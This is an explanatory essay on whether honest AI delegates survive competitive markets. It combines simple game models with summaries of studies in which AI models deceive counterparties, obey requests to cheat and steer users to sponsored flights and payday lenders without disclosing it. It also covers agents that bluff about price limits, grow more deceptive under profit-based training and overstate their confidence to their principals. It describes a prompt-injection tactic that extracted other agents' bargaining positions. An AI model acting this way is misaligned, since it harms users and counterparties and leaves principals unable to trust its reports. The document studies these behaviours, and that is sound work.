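In the car sale, a deceptive delegate always earned its principal $300 more than an honest one, because nobody caught it. In practice, a deceiver may get caught and lose the deal, its reputation or a lawsuit. If this happens often enough and costs enough, honest delegates can survive even among people who care only about money.

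### When deception pays

The two-choice model needs four more letters to include deception. The numbers are still invented.

- g is what a principal gains from a delegate's deception if nobody catches it.
- h is what the other side then loses.
- q is the chance that the other side's delegate catches the deception.
- f is what getting caught costs the deceiver.

A lie does no harm and brings the deceiver nothing if the other side catches it. People without delegates are assumed never to catch a lie, which is an extreme assumption.

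Deceiving another delegate adds (1 − q)g − qf to a principal's expected payoff, where q is the chance of getting caught, g is the gain if the deception goes undetected, and f is the loss if it is caught. Honesty is therefore at least as good for the principal if q is at least g / (g + f). With g = 4 and f = 6, that threshold is 40%.

But f probably falls as deception spreads, because much of the penalty for getting caught is losing later customers to honest competitors, and customers who leave one deceiver may find only other deceivers. Suppose that everyone has a delegate and that f = 6(1 − y), where y is the share of delegates that deceive. The table uses the first case of the two-choice model (c = 2, u = 1, v = 1, w = 3), with g = 4, h = 8 and q = 0.5.

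| Delegates that deceive | Cost of getting caught | Chance of getting caught needed for honesty | Payoff with an honest delegate | Payoff with a deceptive delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 45% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| One third | 4 | 50% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 3 | 57% | −1 | −0.5 |
| All | 0 | 100% | −3 | −1 |

If more than one third of delegates deceive, deception spreads to everyone, because honest users would do better by switching to it. Below that share, deceivers would do better by becoming honest. A fixed fine of at least 4 would remove this tipping point, because the penalty for getting caught would then always be large enough to make honesty the better choice.

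A penalty that marketplaces might use could also lower f. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* for AI merchants that invent product features. The marketplace can't check the features, so it relies on customers' complaints, some of which are mistaken. It estimates an honest seller's complaint rate from the sellers with the lowest rates, sets a limit slightly above that, and lowers the reputation of any seller who exceeds it. In the paper's simulation, the limit was about 7.5%.

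The estimate works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If most sellers lie, a liar can go unpunished because their complaint rate looks normal. Yang and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on an even smaller group of sellers when liars are common, but the marketplace would first have to know that liars are common.

They also assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully. Under their settings, a misled customer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the worst reputation as about one with the best, though this ratio is assumed rather than measured. If q fell by about that much, from 50% to 11%, f would have to rise from 4 to about 33 to keep a delegate honest. A delegate could therefore build trust in many small deals and then lie in a large one.

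### Why nobody gives up a deceptive delegate

When every delegate deceives, each principal gets −1, compared with 1 if every delegate were honest and 0 if nobody had one. Yet no one can do better by being the only one to switch. Switching to an honest delegate gives −3, because the principal still suffers from other people's lies but gains nothing from lying. Switching to having no delegate gives −9, because the person loses v = 1 and is exposed to the full harm of 8.

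Deception thus makes delegates more valuable to each user while making users worse off as a group. A person who gives up a delegate loses 2 in the honest market and 8 in the deceptive one. A provider there could raise the cost of a delegate from 2 to almost 10 before anyone would gain by coming alone. High use, or a willingness to pay high prices, is therefore weak evidence that delegates are good for their users.

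Detecting more lies doesn't help much once everyone deceives (f = 0), because even a deceiver who gets caught 99% of the time does better than an honest delegate. More than two thirds of users would have to become honest together before honesty did better than deception. Better detection lowers that share, to just over one sixth at q = 0.8.

Deception can also undermine a population in which nobody uses delegates. The first honest user gets −1 and soon stops, but the first deceptive user gets 1 − 2 + 4 = 3, because nobody can catch the lie. Others then need delegates to protect themselves, and they do best to choose deceptive ones, because there is no penalty for getting caught when all the existing delegates lie. Payoffs can therefore fall from 0 to −1 without a period of honest use in between.

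So deceptive delegates can spread even when use is below the tipping share that honest ones need. A state of no use lasts only if people catch lies themselves, or recognise delegates and refuse to deal with them.

### When people leave the market

The payoff of −9 applies to someone who gives up their delegate but keeps dealing with strangers who have one. A car buyer might instead buy from a friend, keep their old car, or go to a market that excludes delegates. If everyone else deceives, leaving is better than staying whenever the alternative is worth more than −1.

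Suppose not using a delegate is worth −0.5, and let y be the share of delegates that deceive. An honest user gets 1 − 4y, which is less than −0.5 once more than three eighths of delegates deceive. A deceiver gets −y, which is less than −0.5 only when more than half do. People who refuse to deceive therefore leave first. Their departure raises the share of deceivers until the deceivers also do better without delegates, and corruption ends in no use.

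If the alternative is worth −2, perhaps because people badly need the deal, they stay and everyone deceives. Corruption is therefore most likely to last where people have few alternatives, as in markets for housing or essential supplies.

After a collapse, a group of honest users who could recognise each other might start again, since they would get 1 each. They would have to keep deceivers below one third of the group.

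People leave in much the same order as sellers do in George Akerlof's "market for lemons" (1970). Buyers who can't tell good products from bad pay a price based on average quality. That price is too low for the best sellers, so they withdraw and the average falls. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents that hire other agents from public directories. In its example, an agent hires another to summarise the contract clauses that protect one party from losses. The hired agent runs on a cheap model and returns a fluent summary that is wrong about which party protects which.

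It is less clear whether AI agents will leave a bad market on behalf of their principals. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which four experts competed for four customers. All of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each customer had either a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which. An expensive treatment solved both kinds, while a cheap one solved only small problems. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

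In markets with a single round and no rules, customers always stayed out, except when experts were told to maximise both sides' total payoff. When experts had to solve the customer's problem, every customer took part, even though some experts still overcharged.

Over 16 rounds, by contrast, experts instructed to maximise their own payoff lowered their prices, and almost every customer took part from the fourth round on. But the experts still nearly always planned to use the cheap treatment on big problems. When customers could recognise individual experts, the four customers earned a total of $55, about half the $102 they would have received by staying out.

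Reputation had no consistent effect. With these selfish experts, customers did better when they could not recognise anyone, earning $160. When the experts had no stated goal, being able to recognise them raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184. Erlei and Meub conclude that the customers paid attention to low prices and overlooked the experts' incentive to cheat.

These simulations used one model and only 15 markets for each version of the 16-round game, so other delegates may do better. But the results suggest that a delegate may keep its principal in a market where the principal is losing. Corruption leads to no use only if principals or their delegates detect the losses.

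### A restriction that makes honesty visible

So far, everyone in the model has cared only about their own payoff. In Ao and Wu's model, some people prefer to cooperate and can prove they will by using an AI that cannot cheat. People play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In the numerical example, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

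Selfish people care only about these earnings. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate, so they value mutual cooperation at 6, more than the 5 they would get by cheating a cooperative partner. Nobody can see another person's type, but everyone knows x, the share of conditional cooperators.

Strangers meet in random pairs, and each chooses either this restricted AI or an unrestricted one that can also cheat. Neither AI costs anything. The two people then see each other's choice of AI and act at the same time.

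Without any AI, a conditional cooperator who expects the other side to cooperate with probability p gets 6p by cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) by cheating, so cooperating is at least as good when p is at least one half. Selfish people always cheat, so cooperation is possible only if the share of conditional cooperators, x, is at least one half. At x = 0.4, everyone cheats and earns 1, although 40% of people would like to cooperate.

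Suppose one conditional cooperator adopts the restricted AI. If the other person is also a conditional cooperator, they see the restriction and cooperate, so the adopter gets 6 instead of 1. If the other person is selfish, the adopter gets 0 instead of 1. The expected gain is 5x − (1 − x), which is positive when x is above one sixth. The restricted AI therefore makes cooperation possible when x is between one sixth and one half.

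Not every conditional cooperator adopts a restricted AI. Someone with a free AI can already cooperate with a person whose AI is restricted, so adopting a restricted one helps only when dealing with conditional cooperators who still have a free AI. Each new adopter leaves fewer of these, so the choices are strategic substitutes. If a share m of conditional cooperators have adopted, the gain from joining them is 5x(1 − m) − (1 − x). At x = 0.4, this is zero when m is 0.7, so 70% adopt. Selfish people never adopt, because they would lose the chance to cheat.

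### Why use of the restricted AI falls to zero

Ao and Wu assume that the higher-earning type slowly becomes more common. The extra satisfaction from cooperating doesn't count as earnings. At x = 0.4, a restricted AI earns its user 1.2 on average, slightly more than the 1 that everyone earned before. Selfish people earn 2.12, because 28% of the people they meet have an AI that can't cheat. The selfish share of the population therefore grows.

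As conditional cooperators become rarer, a user of the restricted AI meets more cheats and fewer people who respond to the restriction. In figures calculated from the model, adoption falls faster than the share of cooperators.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them with the restricted AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
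| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adoption approaches zero as the share of conditional cooperators falls toward one sixth. The cooperators don't disappear, because once nobody uses the restricted AI, everyone cheats and earns the same. Without the restricted AI, their share would have stayed at 40%, so the technology enables cooperation for a while but leaves the population more selfish. The same happens from any starting share between one sixth and one half.

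### Hidden restrictions, loopholes and refusals

If people have only a 50% chance of seeing each other's AI, and the other numbers stay the same, adoption stops when conditional cooperators fall to one third of the population instead of one sixth. Lower observability therefore makes the restricted AI less useful but leaves more cooperators in the long run. This result holds only if the chance of seeing the AI is above one third, and Ao and Wu do not fully work out what happens below that.

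Rare loopholes have the opposite effect. If the restriction fails 20% of the time and only the user knows when, other conditional cooperators still trust the restricted AI enough to cooperate, while its user can sometimes avoid being exploited by a cheat. The AI stays attractive until conditional cooperators fall to one seventh of the population, so demand lasts longer but the population ends up with fewer cooperators.

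The loopholes must be rare, because a selfish person could display a restriction that always fails and still be free to cheat. With these numbers, Ao and Wu's result covers failure rates below one third.

The right to refuse a deal makes the largest difference. If people can walk away after seeing the other side's AI, everyone might choose the restricted AI and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people would choose it, because they couldn't get a deal without it. Everyone would then earn 3, so neither cooperators nor selfish people would have an advantage, and the share of cooperators would stay the same.

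But this is only one possible equilibrium. If walking away is worth 0.5, there is another in which all conditional cooperators use the restricted AI and refuse to deal with free ones, while selfish people use free AIs and deal with each other. If 10% of people are conditional cooperators, they earn 0.75 on average and selfish people earn 0.95. The cooperators' share of the population then keeps falling even below one sixth, where it would have stopped falling if people had no right to refuse.

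The good equilibrium is more likely if people expect most others to insist on restricted delegates. If only a few people refuse to deal with unrestricted delegates, they mostly lose deals, but if nearly everyone refuses, a person with an unrestricted delegate has almost nobody to deal with.

### How well the assumptions fit real deals

Random matching makes exploitation easy, but in practice people choose whom to deal with, and those who use restricted delegates could look for each other. If they met only each other, they would earn 3 each, while selfish people who met only each other would earn 1. Selection would then favour the cooperators. Online directories might help them find partners, but a large marketplace that assigns customers to sellers automatically might not.

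The model also leaves out reputation and repeated deals. In the same prisoner's dilemma, someone who cheats a partner once gains 2, but loses 2 in every later deal if the partner cheats from then on as punishment. Cooperation can last between selfish people if the chance of another deal is always at least 50%. Regular suppliers often meet this condition, while two people trading one used car usually don't. A restricted AI can't punish a cheater by cheating back, so its user would have to refuse further deals instead.

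People's characters change slowly, so AI delegates may be very different by the time the decline is complete. Firms could change faster, because profitable ones grow and others imitate them. But in this model, only people who value cooperation for its own sake want the restricted AI, so a firm that cares only about profit would never adopt it.

An honest delegate also protects its principal better than Ao and Wu's restricted AI, which cooperates with everyone, because it can check a seller's claims or demand proof. If these protections raised the victim's earnings from 0 to 0.5 but the cheat still earned 5, the restricted AI would be attractive until cooperators fell to one eleventh of the population. Selfish people would still earn more than cooperators, so their share would keep growing. To stop that growth, the delegate has to reduce what the cheat gains as well as what its principal loses.

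A restricted delegate also does not have to cooperate unconditionally, as the observable contracts described earlier show. The decline is therefore a risk for honest delegates that cannot refuse or respond to a cheat, but not necessarily for all honest delegates.

### Whether competition selects against honesty

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a broader reason to doubt that honest AI will survive. For natural selection to act on AI systems, they must differ, later systems must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI delegates could easily meet these conditions, since providers offer different models, developers copy successful designs, and users switch to delegates that get them better deals.

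Hendrycks expects agents with weaker constraints to do better because they have more options. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" can follow the law whenever that helps it and break it when it won't get caught, while an agent that never breaks the law has only the first option.

A capable deceiver can choose when to lie, which is a serious problem for the threshold on q. Suppose the chance of getting caught is 90% in half of all deals and 10% in the other half. The average is still 50%. In an otherwise honest market, a delegate that always lies gets 0, compared with 1 for an honest one, but a delegate that lies only in the safer half gets 2.5. To deter those lies, f would have to be 36. Detection therefore has to work even in the deals where lies are hardest to catch.

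Having more options can also make an agent less attractive to deal with. Conditional cooperators in Ao and Wu's model want the restricted AI because a visible restriction changes how other people respond. Ao and Wu reach a similar conclusion to Hendrycks about the restricted AI's eventual decline, but for a different reason. In their model, the restriction is useful at first but loses its users because it helps selfish people prosper. If people can refuse to deal with unrestricted delegates, the restricted one may not lose at all.

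In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents competing for contracts became more deceptive when they could revise their own strategies. But the client chose between agents based only on their claims, and agents that lied faced no penalty afterwards. The experiment therefore has f = 0, where the model also predicts that deception will win, so it is weak evidence about markets that punish liars.

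Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, examine how far natural selection can explain the development of advanced AI. One reason for doubt is that people choose which systems to build and copy, which may be more like breeding domestic animals than evolution in the wild. Even a competitive market need not produce selfish machines if customers want obedient ones.

This makes delegates less likely to turn against their own principals. It reassures counterparties less, because an obedient delegate can still lie to them. A breeder who wants a good guard dog selects for loyalty to the owner, not kindness to visitors. Customers will select for honesty towards other people only if they care about it or if dishonesty harms their own interests.

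### When people stop checking

Detection can also weaken because people stop putting effort into it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* compares responsible users, who check an AI's work when the stakes require it, with users who accept the work by default. It describes their choice as a prisoner's dilemma, because accepting the work unchecked saves each person time whatever others do.

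If most people stop checking, careful users may have to lower their standards to keep up, and leaving the shared system becomes harder. The paper calls this "sociotechnical lock-in". In the paper, the payoff for using AI combines the quality of the results per unit of effort with a benefit from using the same system as others. That benefit can keep people in the system while quality falls.

In the deception model, less careful checking reduces q. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the tipping share would fall from one third to zero. Below 0.4, deception would pay even in a completely honest market. People could therefore cause corruption by neglecting to check, even if no one intended to make delegates dishonest.

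Users are tempted to neglect checks when most delegates are honest. If 1% of delegates deceive, a check that catches half of all lies saves its user only 0.01 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.04 per deal. Anyone whose checks cost more than that gains by dropping them, although the checks also help everyone else by deterring liars. As checking declines, deception grows until checks are worth their cost again. A mostly honest market may therefore always contain some deceivers, or alternate between periods of more and less checking.

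*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* also describes two better outcomes. In "stratified assurance", a minority continues to check because they care about accuracy or want to understand the results. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and record where information came from. Small groups may agree on such standards themselves, since each member benefits from following the same standard as the others. The paper is theoretical, so it does not establish how large a minority would be enough.

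Whether honest AI delegates survive may depend on how easily claims can be checked. A delegate that can compare a car's mileage with public records in a second has little reason to skip the check, even if only one seller in a hundred lies. A claim about how the previous owner drove the car is much harder to check, so deception about it is more likely to survive.

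## How delegates come to deceive

Principals, providers and developers can all corrupt a delegate, and so can the other side in a deal.

### Principals who leave the lying unstated

A car seller who writes "get me as much as you can" can avoid thinking about how the delegate will do it, while one who writes "hide the accident" knows they are asking for a lie. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they don't have to ask for it explicitly.

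Participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine report for them. Some told the machine which number to report for each possible roll, some chose one of three sets of examples to train it, and others set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

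| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Through a machine, with exact rules | about 75% |
| Through a machine, with training examples | about 50% |
| Through a machine, with a goal on a dial | about 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, those offered a machine could also report for themselves. About half used the machine, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

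Today's delegates mostly take written instructions. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, but other people who read the instructions judged 40% of them dishonest. The writers did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents. People therefore seem less tempted to cheat when they write instructions than when they set a dial, and a delegate with a slider from "fair" to "best price" might lead to more deception than one with a text box.

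AI models obeyed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and rewarded them for complying. They also ran a tax version of the die task, in which participants declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while four AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

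Suppose 20 of every 100 principals ask for full cheating. Human agents would carry out 5 to 8 of these requests, while machines that obey 95% of the time would carry out 19. So switching to AI delegates could more than double deception even if principals became no less honest. Cheap delegates would increase it further because people would delegate more often.

The researchers also tried to make the models refuse by adding a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting. They put each one either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the principal's message. The ban at the end of the principal's message worked best, but it is the hardest to use widely. In a car sale, the provider would need separate bans on lying about accidents, mileage, rival buyers and deadlines, and would need another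 set of bans for a house sale.

GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, usually refused to cheat after any of the reminders, while the newer GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were harder to deter. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimised the newer models more strongly to please users. All four are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current delegates.

Principals can also deceive by choosing a dishonest delegate instead of giving dishonest instructions. In one study, people saw agents' past die reports and picked an agent to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. A delegate known for lying could therefore gain users, which would help deception spread. However, the die-roll task had no counterparty who could refuse to deal with a known liar.

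Many people might not delegate such tasks. After trying both human and machine agents, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. This preference was strongest among honest participants, so those who keep delegating may be less honest than average.

### Tough opponents make people accept lying

People also become more willing to use a deceptive delegate after a bad negotiation. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, developed a questionnaire about tactics such as lying, withholding information and manipulating emotions. The answers could also serve as settings for an agent that negotiates on a person's behalf.

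In the first study, inexperienced negotiators accepted deception more readily when an agent would do it for them, while experienced negotiators were comfortable with questionable tactics whether or not they used an agent. In the second study, people whose past negotiations had been unpleasant were more willing to deceive.

The third study tested whether a bad experience causes this change. Participants chose settings for an agent that would negotiate for real money. Before using it, they negotiated with what they believed was another person's agent, though the researchers controlled how it behaved. They could then change their settings. People who had faced a tough negotiator became much more willing to have their own agent lie and manipulate emotions.

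These results conflict with earlier work by de Melo and colleagues (2018), who found that people treated others more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they dealt directly. This may be because people who set rules in advance think more about general principles, while people in the middle of a negotiation react to the last offer. Both effects could be real, since people might set up their first delegate fairly and then change its settings after a few frustrating deals.

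If so, deception can start in a market where nobody has lied yet. One delegate bargains hard but honestly, and the person on the other side responds by telling their own delegate to lie. Deception could then spread out of resentment even if lies earn nothing, whereas in the previous section's model it spreads because it is profitable.

Mell and colleagues measured which tactics people would allow, but not how much harm those tactics did. Their agents were also an older kind that followed their settings. A delegate built on a language model might refuse to lie, although the die-roll experiments suggest it would not refuse reliably.

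### Counterparties who manipulate the delegate

The other side can also trick a delegate into harming its own principal. This happened in the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents negotiated over the sale of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer, and each one faced all the others.

The entry that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, putting text in a message that the receiving AI treats as a command. This made other agents reveal their bargaining positions and strategies. The entry then pushed back whenever an agent offered less than that agent had revealed it could accept.

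In the car sale, the buyer's delegate might reveal that the buyer can pay up to $10,000. The seller could then hold out for $9,900, leaving the buyer a gain of $100 instead of the $1,000 they would have gained at $9,000. The delegate has not lied, but the buyer is almost as badly off as if it had been working for the seller.

The agents the tactic was used on gave the entry ratings that placed it in the bottom 4%. These ratings counted towards the overall ranking, so the entry did not win. The winner prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep other agents from extracting the plan. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed, and received some of the best ratings from other agents. A delegate can therefore protect its principal's secrets and still bargain well.

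But the competition's rules made ratings matter, whereas a dissatisfied counterparty costs little in a one-off sale.

This kind of manipulation could spread quickly because the attack is only text, which anyone can copy. An attack that works on one delegate will probably work on others that run on the same model. The person who wrote the winning attack reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, and Vaccaro and colleagues think such techniques may already influence commercial products. But safeguards are also easy to copy, and a provider could add them to all its delegates at once.

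Every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results can't show whether newer models resist hidden commands better. Even a model that ignores such commands might reveal its principal's limit when asked, as some delegates did in the simulated sales described earlier.

### Providers who earn money from sellers

Advertising could pay for free delegates, and it has already begun in AI assistants. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). Within six weeks, the adverts were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

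In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models handle this conflict of interest. Each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking site, with instructions that encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. It had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random, so a model's preference for particular airlines could not explain the results.

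Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table lists the rates for some of the newer models.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended it to well-off users when it could reason at length first.

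The instructions left the choice to the model, and the user had asked for help, so doing what the booking site wanted is a weak excuse for recommending sponsored options. The models also tended to hide the conflict of interest. When they recommended a sponsored option, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

Wu and colleagues found that some models described the sponsored flight in more flattering terms or left out the prices, but the models rarely made false statements about the flights. A rule against false statements would therefore not cover most of this behaviour.

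In other tests, the user's wishes were clearer. When a user asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor, every model suggested a sponsored alternative at least sometimes, and Grok 4.1 always did. When the sponsors included a lender whose loans would probably harm the user, GPT-5.1 recommended it 71% of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the study with ten freely downloadable models and two from OpenAI. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the two from OpenAI 53%. GPT-4o recommended it 45% of the time, well below the roughly 71% implied by the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had since changed the model. These rates are also easy to mismeasure. In an early version of the replication, a limit on the length of the grading model's answers made the sponsored rate appear to be 4.7%.

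The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $700, a difference of about $750 on average. A user who always followed an assistant that picked the sponsored flight 47% of the time would overpay by about $350 per flight. This is far more than most people would pay for an assistant, so a free assistant can still cost its user a lot of money.

When users asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the ten downloadable models and from 53% to 0% for the two from OpenAI. Maier and colleagues tested only assistants that recommend flights, not delegates that buy them. A delegate's user would have to make this request in advance.

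They don't expect better-informed users or price-comparison sites to solve the problem of harmful products. In all 200 of their trials, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender, which makes small, very expensive loans, to a user in financial distress. The other ten models did so in 96% of their trials.

There is less evidence that sponsored advice harms real people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments, with 2,012 participants, by Salvi and colleagues. People chose sponsored e-books much more often when an AI actively promoted them in conversation than when they appeared in ordinary search results. But when participants could give up their book for $1, the two groups' decisions did not differ significantly. The AI changed which books people chose, but the experiments did not establish that people valued those books less.

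Sponsorship can corrupt many delegates at once, because a provider that signs a contract with an airline can change the instructions of every delegate it runs. Sponsorship can also spread to other providers. If advertising pays for one company's delegates, its competitors may have to carry adverts too or charge more than users will pay. Users who notice that a delegate steers them to bad deals have a reason to leave it, but the models seldom disclosed the sponsorship.

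How much a model favours sponsors seems to depend more on its developer than on its age. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro favoured sponsors less than the much older GPT-3.5 did. But Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba released in February 2026, recommended the sponsored flight in 81% of Maier and colleagues' trials, the highest rate of the twelve models.

### Delegates that mislead without instructions

A delegate may also mislead people when no one has asked it to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI agents bargain over groceries such as rice and cooking oil. In each round, the buyer and seller made offers at the same time and could message each other. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the price halfway between the two. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing.

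Each agent received its own price limit and no instruction to lie. In some games one side also knew the other's limit, while in others neither did. Another model, GPT-5.2, read the conversations and rated how honest each agent was about its limit. A score of 0 meant outright lying, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant keeping information private without misleading anyone. Agents that volunteered information scored 3 or 4.

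An honest delegate that keeps its principal's limit private would score 2, but all five models averaged less. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.11, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.23, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each scored about 1.36. One seller running on Opus 4.7 claimed its lowest price was about $1 higher than it was, in a game where most goods cost less than $4.

These scores measure only honesty about price limits, not about defects. GPT-5.2 also graded its own conversations, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* notes that AI judges are known to favour their own output. This bias could have made the OpenAI models look slightly more honest than the Claude models.

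The misleading statements do not seem to have helped much. When the seller knew both limits and the buyer did not, the buyer still got 58% to 70% of the gain. The side that knew less made more extreme offers, and the better-informed side gave way. But each model bargained only against itself, so we can't tell from this experiment how an honest delegate would do against a deceptive one.

This kind of deception comes with the model, so it doesn't need to spread from one delegate to another. Every delegate built on that model has the same tendency to bluff, even if its user would never have asked for it. Newer models were not more honest here. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.7 had the lowest score.

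### Training that rewards winning

Developers who want better negotiators may train AI delegates by rewarding them for the money they make. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, rewarding it for the share of the gain it won from a deal. They trained it as a buyer against an unchanged seller, as a seller against an unchanged buyer, and in both roles against itself.

A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain, which would be $900 in the car sale, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. A trained seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With one training method, the seller's average price was higher than the goods were worth to the buyer, so the buyer would have been better off refusing.

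When the model trained against itself in both roles, it made fewer deals, and the two sides' total gain fell by up to 14% of the gain available. The race between delegates described earlier can therefore happen within a single company that trains its negotiators against each other.

The experiment does not show that lying produced the better prices. The trained agents' messages often stayed bland while their offers became more extreme, so most of the improvement may have come from harder bargaining. The researchers also trained only one model, without letting it reason before it answered.

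In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the same concern in sales pitches. They had two small models write pitches for real electronics from Amazon, and simulated customers chose the pitch they preferred. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning pitches. A second method also taught them to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. GPT-4o then checked the pitches for claims that went beyond the product descriptions.

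| Model and training method | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama, with customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen, with customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

After training, one model's pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The models made such claims even though their instructions told them to be truthful.

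The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%. Misleading pitches increased most for Qwen, which won hardly any more customers, so deception and success were only weakly related in this task.

El and Zou ran similar tests with election messages and social media posts. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour they measured. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

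Real people also preferred the Llama model's trained pitches, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. But neither they nor the simulated customers received the product, so no one could leave a bad review or return a watch case that wasn't silicone. A seller might get a more honest delegate by training it on profits after refunds and complaints.

Deception can spread among delegates without anyone deciding to deceive. A developer may notice that one version of its delegate earns more, keep that version, and never read enough conversations to find out that it earns more by deceiving people. Competitors who lose customers to that developer then have a reason to train their own delegates the same way.

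Neither study suggests that newer models would be immune. Both trained models with about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models might stay honest more reliably during training, or they might be better at finding lies that work.

### Bluffing to win the job

Delegates can also mislead their own principals about how well they will do. If a delegate's provider earns a fee when a car buyer uses it, the delegate might tell the buyer that it can almost certainly get the price below $8,500, even though it expects to fail.

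*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user deciding whether to do a task alone or pay an AI agent to do it. Doing it alone always succeeds, but takes effort worth more to the user than the agent's fee. The agent knows how likely it is to succeed and reports high or low confidence. It receives the fee even if it fails. Some agents always report honestly, while others report whatever earns them the most over two rounds, and the user can't tell them apart.

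Universal honesty cannot be an equilibrium. If users believed that every agent was honest, they would blame bad luck when an agent reported high confidence and then failed. An agent that expected to fail could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Once agents do this, users can no longer fully trust confident reports.

The more a user believes an agent is honest, the more easily they forgive a failure, so a dishonest agent can bluff more often and still be hired again. The presence of honest delegates therefore makes bluffing safer for dishonest ones that users can't tell apart from them.

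An agent can sometimes gain by claiming low confidence, since users don't see how it would have done on tasks they keep for themselves. In the model, though, this happens only when users think most agents are dishonest.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, so when it misreported, it nearly always overstated its chances.

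They also tested the model on multiple-choice maths questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. It was already overconfident outside the game, with average confidence of 82% and accuracy of 73%. The game's incentives widened this gap from about 10 to 19 percentage points. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% in it.

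The bluffing removed 68% of what users could have gained from an honest agent. If an honest agent would save a trusting user $100, this one would save them $32. Telling users exactly how often the agent bluffed would recover only about $20 of the lost $68, because its reports no longer contained enough information to tell good tasks from bad ones.

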